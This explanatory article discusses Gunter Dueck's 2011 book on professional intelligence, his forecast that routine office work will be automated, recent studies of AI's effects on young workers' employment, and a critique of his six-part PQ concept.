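# Gunter Dueck's "Professionelle Intelligenz" (2011) on automating knowledge work

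## Gunter Dueck, the 2011 book and its German readers

*Professionelle Intelligenz: Worauf es morgen ankommt* ("Professional Intelligence: What Will Matter Tomorrow") is a 2011 German-language book by Gunter Dueck, a mathematician who was then Chief Technology Officer of IBM Germany. Dueck argues that computers and the internet will take over routine professional work, meaning office, advisory or technical work that can be done by following set steps or reading answers from a computer. He argues that people will keep their value through "professional intelligence", a mix of social, creative, practical and other abilities that includes the cleverness measured by IQ tests as only one part.

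The book's opening pages, excerpted on Onleihe (2020), the e-book lending service of German public libraries, describe customers who lose their temper when an employee tells them "not my department" or "I'm a temp, I'm new here". Dueck argues that they react this way because people now depend on computer-run processes in which everything has to go smoothly. Employers meanwhile complain that they cannot find skilled staff, although many people are looking for work. Dueck argues that retraining the job-seekers is not enough, because the employers are missing professionalism, which is rare and takes an intelligence "des Gelingens", roughly the ability to make things work out. He calls the degree to which someone has this intelligence their PQ, a label modelled on IQ.

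Dueck (2014) connected the two claims most clearly three years later, in a summary in *Dueck’s Jahrmarkt der Futuristik*, a volume of collected columns. He wrote that individuals can escape the industrialisation of services only by educating themselves to a higher level. Industrialisation here means splitting service work into standard steps that software or cheaper workers can carry out. The advice to the individual therefore depends on the forecast about the economy. It also depends on computers being unable to sell, negotiate and invent, because otherwise a higher education in those skills would offer much less protection.

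### From information theory to IBM

According to his own CV, *Vita Gunter Dueck* (2024), Dueck was born in 1951, studied mathematics and business administration from 1971 to 1975 and took a doctorate in mathematics at Bielefeld University in 1977. He completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 1981 and then taught at Bielefeld as a professor for five years. For a decade he did research with the information theorist Rudolf Ahlswede. They developed a theory of message identification, in which the receiver checks only whether one particular message was sent, rather than working out which message it was. The work won them the 1990 Prize Paper Award of the IEEE Information Theory Society.

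In 1987 Dueck moved to IBM's scientific centre in Heidelberg, where he founded a large group that solved optimisation problems for industry. He also helped build IBM Germany's data-warehouse business, which stores and analyses companies' data. Later he worked on the company's strategy and on what it called cultural change. He was Chief Technology Officer until August 2011, when he left at sixty for what the CV calls his "Unruhestand", a pun on "Ruhestand", the German word for retirement, that replaces "rest" with "unrest".

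One of Dueck's last jobs at IBM bears directly on the book. At Christmas 2008, as he recalls, the company put him in charge of a new growth area called "dynamic infrastructures". In a podcast transcript from IBM he describes leading a small, hand-picked team that was to shape the new business in Germany. Around the CeBIT computer fair of March 2009, the industry settled on the name "cloud" for this business, in which customers would share computing capacity over the internet rather than run all their own machines. Dueck was not keen on the name at first. By early 2011 he was writing that cloud computing would industrialise information technology itself. He later pointed out something the server makers had overlooked, that firms that share servers need fewer of them, just as people who share cars need fewer cars. By 2014 IBM had sold its Intel-server business to Lenovo.

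Dueck therefore knew the process from the selling side and had seen it reach his own employer. This experience is a better basis for prediction than speculation, but it comes from a single industry, whose product is easier to standardise than most advice or care.

### The column and the earlier books

Computer scientists in Germany knew Dueck mainly as a columnist. Since 1999 he had written every two months for *Informatik-Spektrum*, the members' journal of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society. The column's name, "beta-inside", comes from software versions. Dueck uses "alpha" for glossy brochures and polished appearances, and "beta" for the real thing with its faults showing. The columns mix forecast, complaint and satire, and he used them to try out much of what went into his books.

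*Professionelle Intelligenz* follows from two of those books. *Lean Brain Management*, published in German in 2006, is a satire on the de-skilling of work. It mockingly proposes cutting back on intelligence everywhere, so that clever systems do the thinking and unskilled workers operate them. According to the publisher's description of the 2008 English edition, almost any job would then take a week to learn. Its example is a physician responsible only for measles in Ohio, who answers telephone calls by sending out the one prescription. Schools and universities become superfluous. Financial Times Deutschland and getAbstract, a company that sells book summaries, gave the book their business book prize. In *Buchbesprechung LeanBrainManagement*, a review that Dueck keeps on his own website, Seitz (2014) quotes him as saying that the satire grew out of anger. Seitz also plays on Dueck's image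 of screen-back advice, in which an adviser reads answers off a monitor while the client sees only its back.

Dueck made his argument openly in *Aufbrechen!* ("Set Out!"), published in early 2010. The book grew out of a 2008 foresight exercise by the German research ministry, for which he and a small team had drafted sketches of the future. He asked what Germany should do once the internet has industrialised its services and customers do for themselves, unpaid, much of what they once paid a bank or an adviser to do. He proposed a national programme to build new occupations and industries around things that "the computer cannot do itself", and named self-driving cars, 3D printing and synthetic biology as places to start. In a follow-up column titled "Leichenpredigt zu Lebzeiten" (a funeral sermon for someone still alive), he complained that companies were pressing ahead with industrialisation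 to cut costs and were building nothing new in its place.

A programme for a country leaves open what a single bank clerk or engineer should do in the meantime, and in the CV Dueck presents *Professionelle Intelligenz* as his answer to that question. He had made the forecast mainly in 2010, and the 2011 book largely takes it as given and turns to the individual. In his English CV, *Vita Gunter Dueck* (2018), he summarises the book without mentioning automation. He writes that humans have several intelligences, among them intellectual, emotional and creative ones, which together can form "a vivid sense of professionalism".

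Eichborn, which had published Dueck's *Abschied vom Homo Oeconomicus* in 2008, was probably the first publisher, although his CV names no publisher for the 2011 title. Campus, which published his next book, issued the e-book. In an interview after he left IBM, Dueck told Oliver Gassner that readers were urging him almost daily to press his publisher for electronic editions. The book had no English translation when the blogger Joachim Schlosser reviewed it in *Gunter Dueck’s book Professional Intelligence and Seth Godin’s Linchpin* on schlosser.info, and he referred English readers to *Lean Brain Management* instead.

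Dueck also condensed the book into a six-page column of the same name, *Professionelle Intelligenz* (2011), in *Informatik-Spektrum*. It appeared in an issue devoted to artificial intelligence, probably by chance, since it stands under his usual heading and apart from the themed articles. The contents page, Informatik Spektrum's *Ausgabe 5/2011 Sonderheft* (2011), is a useful record of what German computer scientists meant by the term that year. The main articles deal with description logics (formal languages for stating facts and drawing inferences from them), planning, the estimation of uncertain states in autonomous systems, spatial cognition and the semantic web, and no title refers to a machine that writes essays or holds conversations.

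### Routine work, generative AI and exposure

Work is routine if somebody can write down its steps in advance. A clerk who checks an application against a list of conditions does routine work, even if the list is long and takes years of training to understand. Dueck came close to this definition in an interview with the careers magazine karriereführer (2013), where he described processes as structured sequences for something that people know exactly beforehand. In non-routine work, such as calming a client whose case fits no form or settling a quarrel between two departments, people have to work out the steps themselves because no manual covers them.

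Most occupations contain both kinds, and employers can shift the boundary. Dueck illustrated this in a later column with *shuhari*, the three stages of learning in Japanese martial arts. At *shu*, the apprentice practises every move exactly as prescribed. At *ha*, the student begins to vary the moves and cope with surprises, and at *ri*, the master no longer relies on the rules. Dueck worried that standardised processes hold everyone at *shu*. He asked whether a bank adviser may still develop a personal style and whether there will still be masters. In another column, he described a doctor who is tempted to choose an ordinary diagnosis over an unusual one, because the unusual one falls outside the process and would have to be justified in writing. The doctor's work has become more routine even though the patient's illness has not, and routine work is much easier to hand to a machine.

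Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other content after learning patterns from very many examples. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made them familiar to the public, came out in November 2022, eleven years after the book. Dueck was writing about web portals, search engines and company software, which retrieve stored answers or follow programmers' rules. A task that nobody can reduce to rules is fairly safe from automation by such software. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the rules down first, so whether a task can be reduced to rules no longer determines whether a computer can do it.

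Researchers who study the effects of such systems on work often use the term AI exposure for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a travel agent's job consists of ten equally large tasks and AI could help with six of them, the exposure is 60 per cent. This figure does not show whether the agency will dismiss staff, serve more customers with the same people or carry on as before. The agent's pay could rise if the remaining four tasks become the scarce part of the job. Exposure is therefore weak evidence that jobs will be lost, and somewhat better evidence that their content will change.

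### Reception

*Professionelle Intelligenz* came third among the 2011 books of the year at the online portal changeX and eleventh in the non-fiction category of the readers' vote at LovelyBooks, a German website for book lovers. Also in 2011, the trade paper *Computerwoche* placed Dueck 57th among the 100 most influential people in German information technology and telecommunications. Dueck reports all three placings himself, in his CV, *Vita Gunter Dueck*, but they are specific and modest enough to be believable.

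Dueck's CV records that three of his other books were among the ten nominees for the German business book prize, in 2008, 2013 and 2015, and that *Schwarmdumm* ("Swarm-Stupid") reached sixth place on a bestseller list, but it lists nothing similar for *Professionelle Intelligenz*. Because the CV is so thorough about honours, the gap suggests that the book was popular with his existing followers but did not reach many other readers. According to a publisher's blurb for his *Platons grotesker Irrtum* (2010), more than 5,000 people regularly read "Daily Dueck", the short pieces he had been posting on his website every two weeks since 2005. A few thousand loyal readers can make a large difference to a book's result in an online vote.

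Dueck drew more public attention than the book did. According to karriereführer, the weekly *Die Zeit* called him the "Hofnarr der digitalen Elite" (court jester of the digital elite). In 2012 the Pirate Party, then on the rise in German politics, asked him to run for Federal President against Joachim Gauck. Readers such as Schlosser commented on the book itself. Schlosser recommended it warmly and relayed Amazon reviewers' complaint that its reasoning was thin.

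In his 2014 introduction, Dueck wrote that he had predicted the end of whole service industries, warned of burnout and feared for Germany's prosperity, and that he had suffered because readers wanted to dismiss him as a "Hofnarr" (court jester). A jester may tell the truth, but nobody has to act on it. An acquaintance had told Dueck that since 1999 he must have trodden on every reader's toes at least once.

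Dueck was partly to blame for the trouble, because he wrote forecasts and jokes in the same voice. His 2009 satire *Direkt-Karriere* pretends to teach readers how to win promotion without working, by faking the neurosis that suits the management post. Amazon reviewers scolded him as though he had meant it, and some of his superiors at IBM also misread it and told him so "very emphatically". By his own account, one of his protests also turned out to be a forecast. He wrote *Lean Brain Management* against the idea of simplifying every job until anyone could do it after an hour's instruction, and when karriereführer asked him in 2013 which of his bad ideas had unfortunately come true, he named that one.

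## The prediction that routine professional work will be automated

Dueck predicts that a job will lose its value in stages. A firm first divides a service into standard steps, which every employee follows in the same order with every client. It then transfers the knowledge needed for each step from employees to software, so that an employee mostly types in the client's details and reads out the result. The firm can then hire someone with less training at lower pay, or put the program online and let clients enter their own details.

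In his review on schlosser.info, Joachim Schlosser illustrates this with an insurance agent who asks questions while a program works out the best tariff. Suppose the agent once knew the tariffs of several insurers and could tell which exclusions would hurt a roofer with a weak knee. The insurer then replaces the conversation with a questionnaire about age, occupation, past illnesses and desired cover. A program matches the answers to the tariffs, so the agent no longer has to know them or their exclusions. The agent now gives screen-back advice, in which their only advantage over the client is being able to see the screen. A comparison website removes that advantage by showing clients the results directly, and a call-centre worker with a few weeks' training can read them out just as well as the agent.

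Schlosser also mentions a travel agent who reads out a portal's reviews of places she doesn't know, and a used-car dealer who goes by the list price and never looks at the car. The dealer's case is a little different, because looking at the car would reveal things the list leaves out, so standardisation makes the service worse as well as cheaper.

The final stage is the least certain. Clients who could compare policies at home may still pay somebody to do it for them, or to take responsibility if the policy turns out to be wrong. A cheaper service may also attract enough new customers to keep the staff busy. Dueck's sequence explains why a firm could do without its advisers, but not how many firms will do so or how soon.

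Nor does Dueck expect every adviser to end up out of work. Dueck's undated slides, *Excellence Culture & Humane Keeping of Techies*, include a table headed "Upgrade for your future or be industrialized", in which each of today's jobs has a cheap successor and a demanding one:

| Cheap version | Present job | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who only swaps parts | Mechanic | "Machine whisperer" |
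| Online shop | Sales rep | Seller who can "fulfill dreams" |
| Coder | Software designer | Provider of a "solution" |
| Low-priced product | Quality brand | "Life-style feeling" |
| Call-centre worker | Bank clerk | "Real professional" |
| Low-skilled worker on the minimum wage | Expert | "Creating professional" |

In the last row, which generalises the others, the ordinary expert in the middle disappears, and people either move up or fall to the minimum wage. The table is imprecise in places. It lists a quality brand alongside jobs, and it groups an online shop, which replaces the sales rep with software, with a call centre, which replaces the bank clerk with lower-paid people. More seriously, it does not show how many people move up and how many move down. If nine out of ten bank clerks go to the call centre and one becomes a "real professional", the advice to upgrade cannot work for most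 of them.

The table could explain why employers in the book's opening pages complain that they cannot find staff even though many people are looking for work. The job-seekers would be qualified for the work in the middle column, while the employers are recruiting for the work in the right-hand one. But employers also fail to fill posts when the pay is too low or the job is in the wrong town, and Dueck gives no figures in those pages that would rule this out.

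### The task model and the 2013 estimates

Economists made this argument more exactly eight years before the book. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane treated a job as a set of tasks and asked which ones a computer could perform by following explicit rules. They argued that as computing gets cheaper, employers buy more of it for these routine tasks. Demand then rises for people who solve unfamiliar problems and handle complicated communication, because computers make them more productive.

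Dueck distinguishes routine from other work in nearly the same way as Autor, Levy and Murnane, who also measured how work changed, using American data from 1960 to 1998. They estimated that shifts in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. This supports the idea behind Dueck's table that a job such as "bank clerk" can keep its title while the work changes.

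Two years after Dueck's book, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". With the help of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether 70 occupations were automatable. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations, using official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one requires. They identified creativity and social skill as two of the main obstacles to automation, and Dueck lists both among the qualities that will keep people employable.

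Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2015), writing for the German labour ministry, objected to assessing occupations as a whole. They first applied Frey and Osborne's American estimates to German occupations and found 42 per cent of jobs at high risk of automation. When they looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, the share fell to 12 per cent. People with the same job title do different things, and many in supposedly automatable occupations spend part of the day explaining, persuading or dealing with exceptions. Dueck's table is closer to this approach than to Frey and Osborne's, since it splits each occupation into parts.

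Unlike these economists, Dueck attaches no share of jobs, date or wage loss to his forecast. The closest figures for his row on bank clerks come from IBE (2025), an employment research institute in Ludwigshafen that uses data from the Federal Employment Agency's research institute. It puts the substitution potential of bank clerks, roughly the share of their tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could do, at almost 80 per cent. The figure is 17 per cent for relationship managers, who look after a bank's clients personally, and 80 per cent for industrial mechanics, another of Dueck's examples. The contrast between clerk and relationship manager fits the table very well. But substitution potential, like AI exposure, does not by itself mean job losses.

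Dueck was early in focusing on the automation of office work. According to ÖAW-ITA (2026), the technology-assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, policy debates in the 2010s concentrated on the networked factory ("Industrie 4.0"), and generative AI has since shifted attention away from factories.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how susceptible each task is to language models, the technology behind chatbots, and divided the occupations into five groups.

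Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 at the end in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others. The much-quoted figure of 19 per cent is the gap between 89 and 110, as a share of 110. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it would be wrong to say that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs have lost them.

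Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. The firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, so the loss mostly affected people who were never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divide occupations by how people use AI in them, using data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the chatbot. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, where users mostly work alongside it. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same three economists add that young workers lost ground in occupations built on codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks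 and written procedures contain. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words or rules. A job that consists of written procedures is very close to what Dueck calls routine.

Customer service, one of the occupations with this age pattern, also raises a difficulty for Dueck's table. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, charts employment in the field by age and reports that older workers' numbers held steady or grew while young workers were the first to suffer. Customer service is roughly the work done in Dueck's call centre, where the bank clerk who fails to upgrade ends up. If AI reduces hiring there too, the low-paid job that Dueck presents as the bad outcome in the left-hand column may not be available, and the clerk could end up worse off than the table shows.

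It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for doubt. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP firms than in national surveys. The most important doubt concerns education. In the main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank to about 9 points, and the statistical evidence for it became weak.

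This could mean that the job market for young graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean that AI hurts graduates because a degree mostly certifies codified knowledge, in which case holding education constant would hide part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These results limit how much AI could have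 raised unemployment among recent graduates, but they do not contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a less exposed job counts as employed.

### France and Germany

French data show a similar change in entry-level hiring. In the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks than in other occupations. Fewer contracts also ended, and total staff did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

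The trade press reported this with more dramatic numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* cites the central bank's study and reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Both figures measure hiring. If fewer people also leave their jobs, 75,000 fewer contracts do not mean 75,000 fewer people in work. A fall in hiring also does not show how much of the fall AI caused.

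Two research institutes published results for Germany within a month of each other in autumn 2026, and their results differ less than they seem to. The Munich-based ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduced an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. A news-agency report, Knauth's *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), gives the main figures. Full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from about 279,000 in 2022 to 239,000, or by 14 per cent. Data entry and word processing top the list of these occupations, followed by software development and bookkeeping. Yet employment across all ages grew by 1.8 per cent in exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 per cent in the others.

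The Federal Employment Agency's research institute (IAB) had reported more reassuring results in October. *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) found that full-time employment since 2022 had developed better in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, by almost 6 percentage points for people in their thirties and about 5 for those aged 40 to 64. Among 20- to 29-year-olds it had developed worse, by 1.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant but was growing.

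The 14 per cent and the 1.2 points measure different things. The ifo figure is a fall within exposed occupations, and a smaller generation of young people or a weak economy would also contribute to it. The IAB figure is a difference between occupations, and its age group includes people in their late twenties who have worked for several years. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, including these workers would make the effect look smaller. Both institutes agree that exposed occupations as a whole have not shrunk, which is evidence against the prediction that routine office work would largely be gone by now.

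IAB researchers found that, among people in their twenties, higher exposure was associated with falling employment in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree. They saw this as a possible warning sign in an area that the public debate had neglected. The non-degree occupations include Dueck's favourite example, the bank clerk, since German bank clerks typically qualify through an apprenticeship.

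All these comparisons begin around 2022, so they miss the years in which Dueck's mechanism would have worked through online banking, travel portals and comparison sites. Checking whether the number of bank or travel-agency staff fell during those years would test his forecast more directly. The recent figures test the broader claim that work people can write down disappears first when computers improve.

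### AI and the other possible causes

Much of the recent decline in young people's employment probably has little to do with computers. Young people's jobs are especially sensitive to the business cycle, and in occupations concentrated in weakening sectors of the German economy, their employment fell by 4.2 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The IAB researcher Oliver Schlenker concludes that the weak economy caused most of the decline and that AI played a rather minor part. In the institute's figures, higher AI exposure was associated with only a slight decline in young people's employment, while the slump was associated with a marked decline that grew over the years.

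German employers give much the same account. In the ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), a survey with the job platform Stepstone, 29 per cent of human-resources managers said they were hiring no beginners. Of these, 38 per cent gave a lack of need for staff as a reason and only 4 per cent named AI and automation, or about one in a hundred of all the managers surveyed. The true share may be higher, because a manager whose department needs nobody now that software writes the routine letters could truthfully tick "no need for staff".

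A weak economy cannot explain everything, though, because a slump would not by itself mainly affect young workers in exposed occupations. In the American data, the gap stayed almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how strongly each occupation depends on interest rates. It also persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

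Offshoring is harder to separate from AI. A firm that can let an employee work from home can often hire somebody in a cheaper country, and a job done entirely on a screen is also a good candidate for automation. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to how far an occupation allows remote work. In the payroll study, controlling for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only slightly, from about 18 to 15 points. Dueck's industrialisation covers both offshoring and automation, and the difference matters little to a young job-seeker in Stuttgart, but it matters a good deal to anyone using these figures to measure what AI can do.

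Online self-service is the cause closest to Dueck's argument, but none of these studies isolates its effect. When customers move to a banking app and the bank stops taking on trainees at the counter, the statistics show fewer young people in an exposed occupation, just as if a language model had taken over the work.

The computer scientist and philosopher Jürgen Geuter doubts that the saving is real. In the interview *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("AI Means More Work in the End"), Geuter (2026) says it is an economic misunderstanding to think that introducing AI always makes firms more productive, and that many companies are merely imitating one another. This would contradict an early step in the sequence Dueck predicts, in which software makes the expert's knowledge cheap. If employees have to check and correct what the system produces, the firm has added a task to the process. The growth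 of employment in exposed German occupations is compatible with Geuter's view. The fall in hiring of beginners fits it less well, unless firms are cutting back because they expect savings that never arrive.

It is also possible that most German firms have barely begun. *KI erreicht den Arbeitsmarkt*, in the trade magazine *manage it*, reports, citing the IAB, that the share of German establishments using generative AI rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to almost 25 per cent in 2025. The IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) gives a similar figure from the IAB's annual survey of establishments for 2025, in which 24 per cent used generative AI, 9 per cent planned to, and 67 per cent had no such plans. Even the firms that use it may not have changed much. *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, found that three years after the chatbot's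 release German firms were still experimenting with it more than using it strategically, partly because they need applications that are reliable and legally safe.

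## What Dueck means by professional intelligence

Dueck distinguishes his intelligence "des Gelingens" (of making things work out) from knowledge and from the ability to solve number puzzles quickly. In the book's opening pages, he grants that jobs require cleverness too. But people at work also have to present, settle conflicts, sell, negotiate and invent, and he asks what these tasks have to do with IQ.

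Dueck's example is the brainstorming session. A boss shuts very intelligent people in a room and tells them to be creative for fifteen minutes, and a moderator begs them to let go of every rule they have learnt. Dueck concludes that ordinary intelligence must get in the way of ideas, since the participants have to switch it off. This goes too far, because the moderator wants people to stop criticising ideas for a while, and they will need their ordinary intelligence again to choose which ideas to pursue.

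Dueck admits in the same pages that he cannot define professional intelligence with scientific exactness. He adds that intelligence researchers are no better off, because they still have competing theories and many of them joke that intelligence is whatever the IQ test measures. The comparison is only half fair, because despite this disagreement psychologists have tests that give a person roughly the same score on two occasions, so anyone can check whether high scorers do better at work. Dueck offers no such test for PQ in the opening pages or in his slides.

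Dueck's idea fits a broader conception of intelligence that some psychologists use. In this conception, as Funke (2021) points out in *Intelligenz*, intelligent action means adapting to one's surroundings and shaping them to one's advantage. An employee who gets a stalled order moving again is intelligent in that sense, whatever their IQ.

### The six parts

Schlosser's review on schlosser.info quotes the book's names for six parts of professional intelligence, and Dueck gives them short English labels in his slides. Neither list includes examples, so the ones below are invented. They all concern a manager whose firm is replacing the heating in an occupied block of flats.

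- IQ is "the normal intelligence of the mind", or structure, planning and organisation. The manager finds an order of work in which no flat goes without heating for more than a day.
- EQ is the emotional intelligence "of the heart and cooperation", or empathy. The manager notices that the electrician has gone quiet in meetings, and learns that the plumbers keep blocking the cable shafts.
- VQ is the vital intelligence "of instinct and action", or will power, energy and passion. When a delivery fails on a Friday afternoon, the manager rings suppliers until one of them finds a pump.
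- AQ, for "attraction", is the intelligence of sensibility and of instinctive desire and joy. The manager shows the tenants a finished flat, and they start asking when it will be their turn.
- CQ, for "creation", is intuitive curiosity, or creativity and openness. The cellar has no room for the new tank, so the manager looks around and suggests the disused coal store.
- MQ is the "sense of meaning", a feeling for what is important. The manager lets a deadline slip because a tenant has just come home from hospital and needs a warm flat more than the firm needs a punctual invoice.

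AQ is the hardest to define. The book seems to define it as a sensitivity to what is desirable, whereas the slides call it a "Talent for Attraction", and a person may well have the sensitivity without the talent. Dueck's description of a good seller in the slides fits the talent better. Such a seller understands what clients want and gets strangers to like them at once, even on the telephone.

The slides define PQ itself as "Integrated Professionality", which leaves open how the parts combine. They might add up, so that a planner's brilliance makes up for a little rudeness, or the result might depend on the weakest part, so that the same rudeness drives away the electrician and stops the job. Dueck's complaint about employees who say "not my department" suggests that the result depends on the weakest part, since that answer can ruin a process in which everything else worked.

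Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences has a related problem. Gardner holds that a person's intelligences are independent, but critics have found that people who do well on one tend to do well on others. If Dueck's six parts also overlap, giving each its own quotient creates a false impression of precision.

### Arete

In Dueck's account, a professional produces *arete*, Greek for excellence. According to Schlosser, Dueck means something whose beauty everyone recognises, whether it is an object, a piece of intellectual work or the way somebody performs a service. The agent with the questionnaire can't supply arete, because every agent with the same program gives the same answer.

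Dueck knew that arete is hard to define. In *Dürftige Studien oder Was ist Charisma?*, Dueck (2014) lists it with courage, love and beauty among the things about which philosophers fill whole libraries. He remarks that Socrates takes apart everyone else's view of them but never supplies the solution.

The phrase "everyone recognises" is hard to apply to everyday work, because people can't always tell at the time whether the work they receive is excellent. Diners can judge a meal as they eat it, but a roofer with a weak knee finds out whether the insurance advice was excellent only when the knee gives way, perhaps ten years later. Until then, a charming bad adviser and a good one look much the same.

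A person can make things work out without creating something excellent. In *Street Smarts und Meeting Smarts* (2014), Dueck recalls a very highly paid participant in a long consulting project who talked entirely in slogans and seemed not to understand the subject. Dueck lost every argument to him and suggested during a break that such people ought to be fired. A board member smiled and explained that the man had no opinions of his own, because the board supplied them, and that he won every meeting. Dueck came to see him as a "Meeting Samurai" serving his lord, and wondered whether there might be a separate intelligence for meetings. From his employer's point of view, the man plainly had an intelligence "des Gelingens" (of making things work out), though hardly anyone would call what he produced arete (excellence).

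### The 1945 study

The same column reprints a paragraph from the book in which Dueck cites evidence that practical ability differs from IQ. The evidence comes from a 1945 paper by Janke and Havighurst on ability and social status in a town in the American Midwest. They gave sixteen-year-olds an intelligence test and the Minnesota Mechanical Assembly Test, which measures practical mechanical skill, and compared the average scores by social class, with A/B as the highest class.

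| Social class | Mean IQ | Mean mechanical score |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 128 | 46.8 |
| C | 112 | 51.6 |
| D | 104 | 48.8 |
| E | 98 | 53 |

Dueck offers two interpretations. One is that upper-class children are clever but have no practical talent, while lower-class children have practical talent but are not clever. The other is that children learn what people teach them.

IQ falls at every step down the table, but the mechanical score rises, falls and rises again. The lowest class's mechanical score is 6.2 points above the highest class's. Dueck's paragraph doesn't give the number of children in each class or the spread of their scores, so readers can't tell from it whether 6.2 points is a large difference or whether the dip at class D is due to chance.

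We also can't infer much about individuals from class averages. Within each class, the children with higher IQs could still have been the better mechanics, so the two abilities could be linked in the way Dueck wants to deny. The second reading is about causes, which the table cannot establish. Children in class E may have repaired more bicycles, but the classes differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned children at random to workshops or libraries. At most, the figures show that a social group can lead on one test and trail on another. They don't measure empathy, will power or a sense of meaning, and mechanical skill is not one of the six parts of professional intelligence.

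### The objections of readers

The Amazon reviewers whom Schlosser answers found the reasoning thin and complained that no normal person could have all the abilities Dueck demands.

On justification, Schlosser replies that scientists have seldom established disruptive changes in their own field without help from outsiders and interdisciplinary thinkers. This may be true, and it is a reason to listen to Dueck, but it is not evidence that his claims are correct.

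Schlosser has a better answer to the complaint about excessive demands. He says the abilities form a spectrum, and that people should know all of it but may set their own priorities. He adds that Dueck explains this in the book. Still, the critics had some reason for alarm, because one of Dueck's slides lists about 25 competencies, from body language to "process-empathy", and includes leadership twice.

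Dueck (2016) also makes the critics' case himself in *Stärken stärken, Schwächen schwächen*. He asks readers to imagine being astronomers who had to become pilots, or pilots who had to become surgeons. They would have to forget skills they had mastered over years and start again as apprentices, in a subject they may almost hate because it is destroying the one they loved. He asks whether they would have any talent for it and answers "Wahrscheinlich nicht" (probably not). A bank clerk whose strengths have all lost their value at once gets little help from choosing their own priorities.

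### Whether PQ matters more than IQ

Dueck says in the opening pages that he thought of explaining in ten short chapters why PQ is more important than IQ. Taken literally, this is almost true by definition, because IQ is one part of PQ and a whole can hardly matter less than its part. The claim is interesting only if the other five parts together contribute more to success at work than IQ does.

Many psychologists would object to that. In *Wir brauchen die Schlauen*, a 2013 article in *Die Zeit*, the psychologists Elsbeth Stern and Aljoscha Neubauer describe a debate that swings between two extremes. At one extreme, people treat intelligence as a dubious construct and think enthusiasm, motivation or "so-called emotional intelligence" matters more for success.

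Researchers usually measure how well a test predicts job performance by the correlation between scores and performance, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51 for general mental ability, a figure that personnel psychologists quoted for two decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31, arguing that such estimates had overcorrected for researchers being able to observe only the people employers hired. At 0.31, differences in ability account for about a tenth of the differences in performance. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same prepared questions, did better at 0.42. Dueck is right that an IQ test misses most of what makes somebody good at a job, although much of the rest may be luck, health or a decent boss rather than any kind of intelligence.

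Emotional intelligence predicts performance. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2011) combined earlier studies and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.30, depending on the kind of test, which is close to the revised figure for mental ability. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman (2010) had found that emotional intelligence helped in jobs that require people to manage feelings, such as dealing with customers, but not in other jobs.

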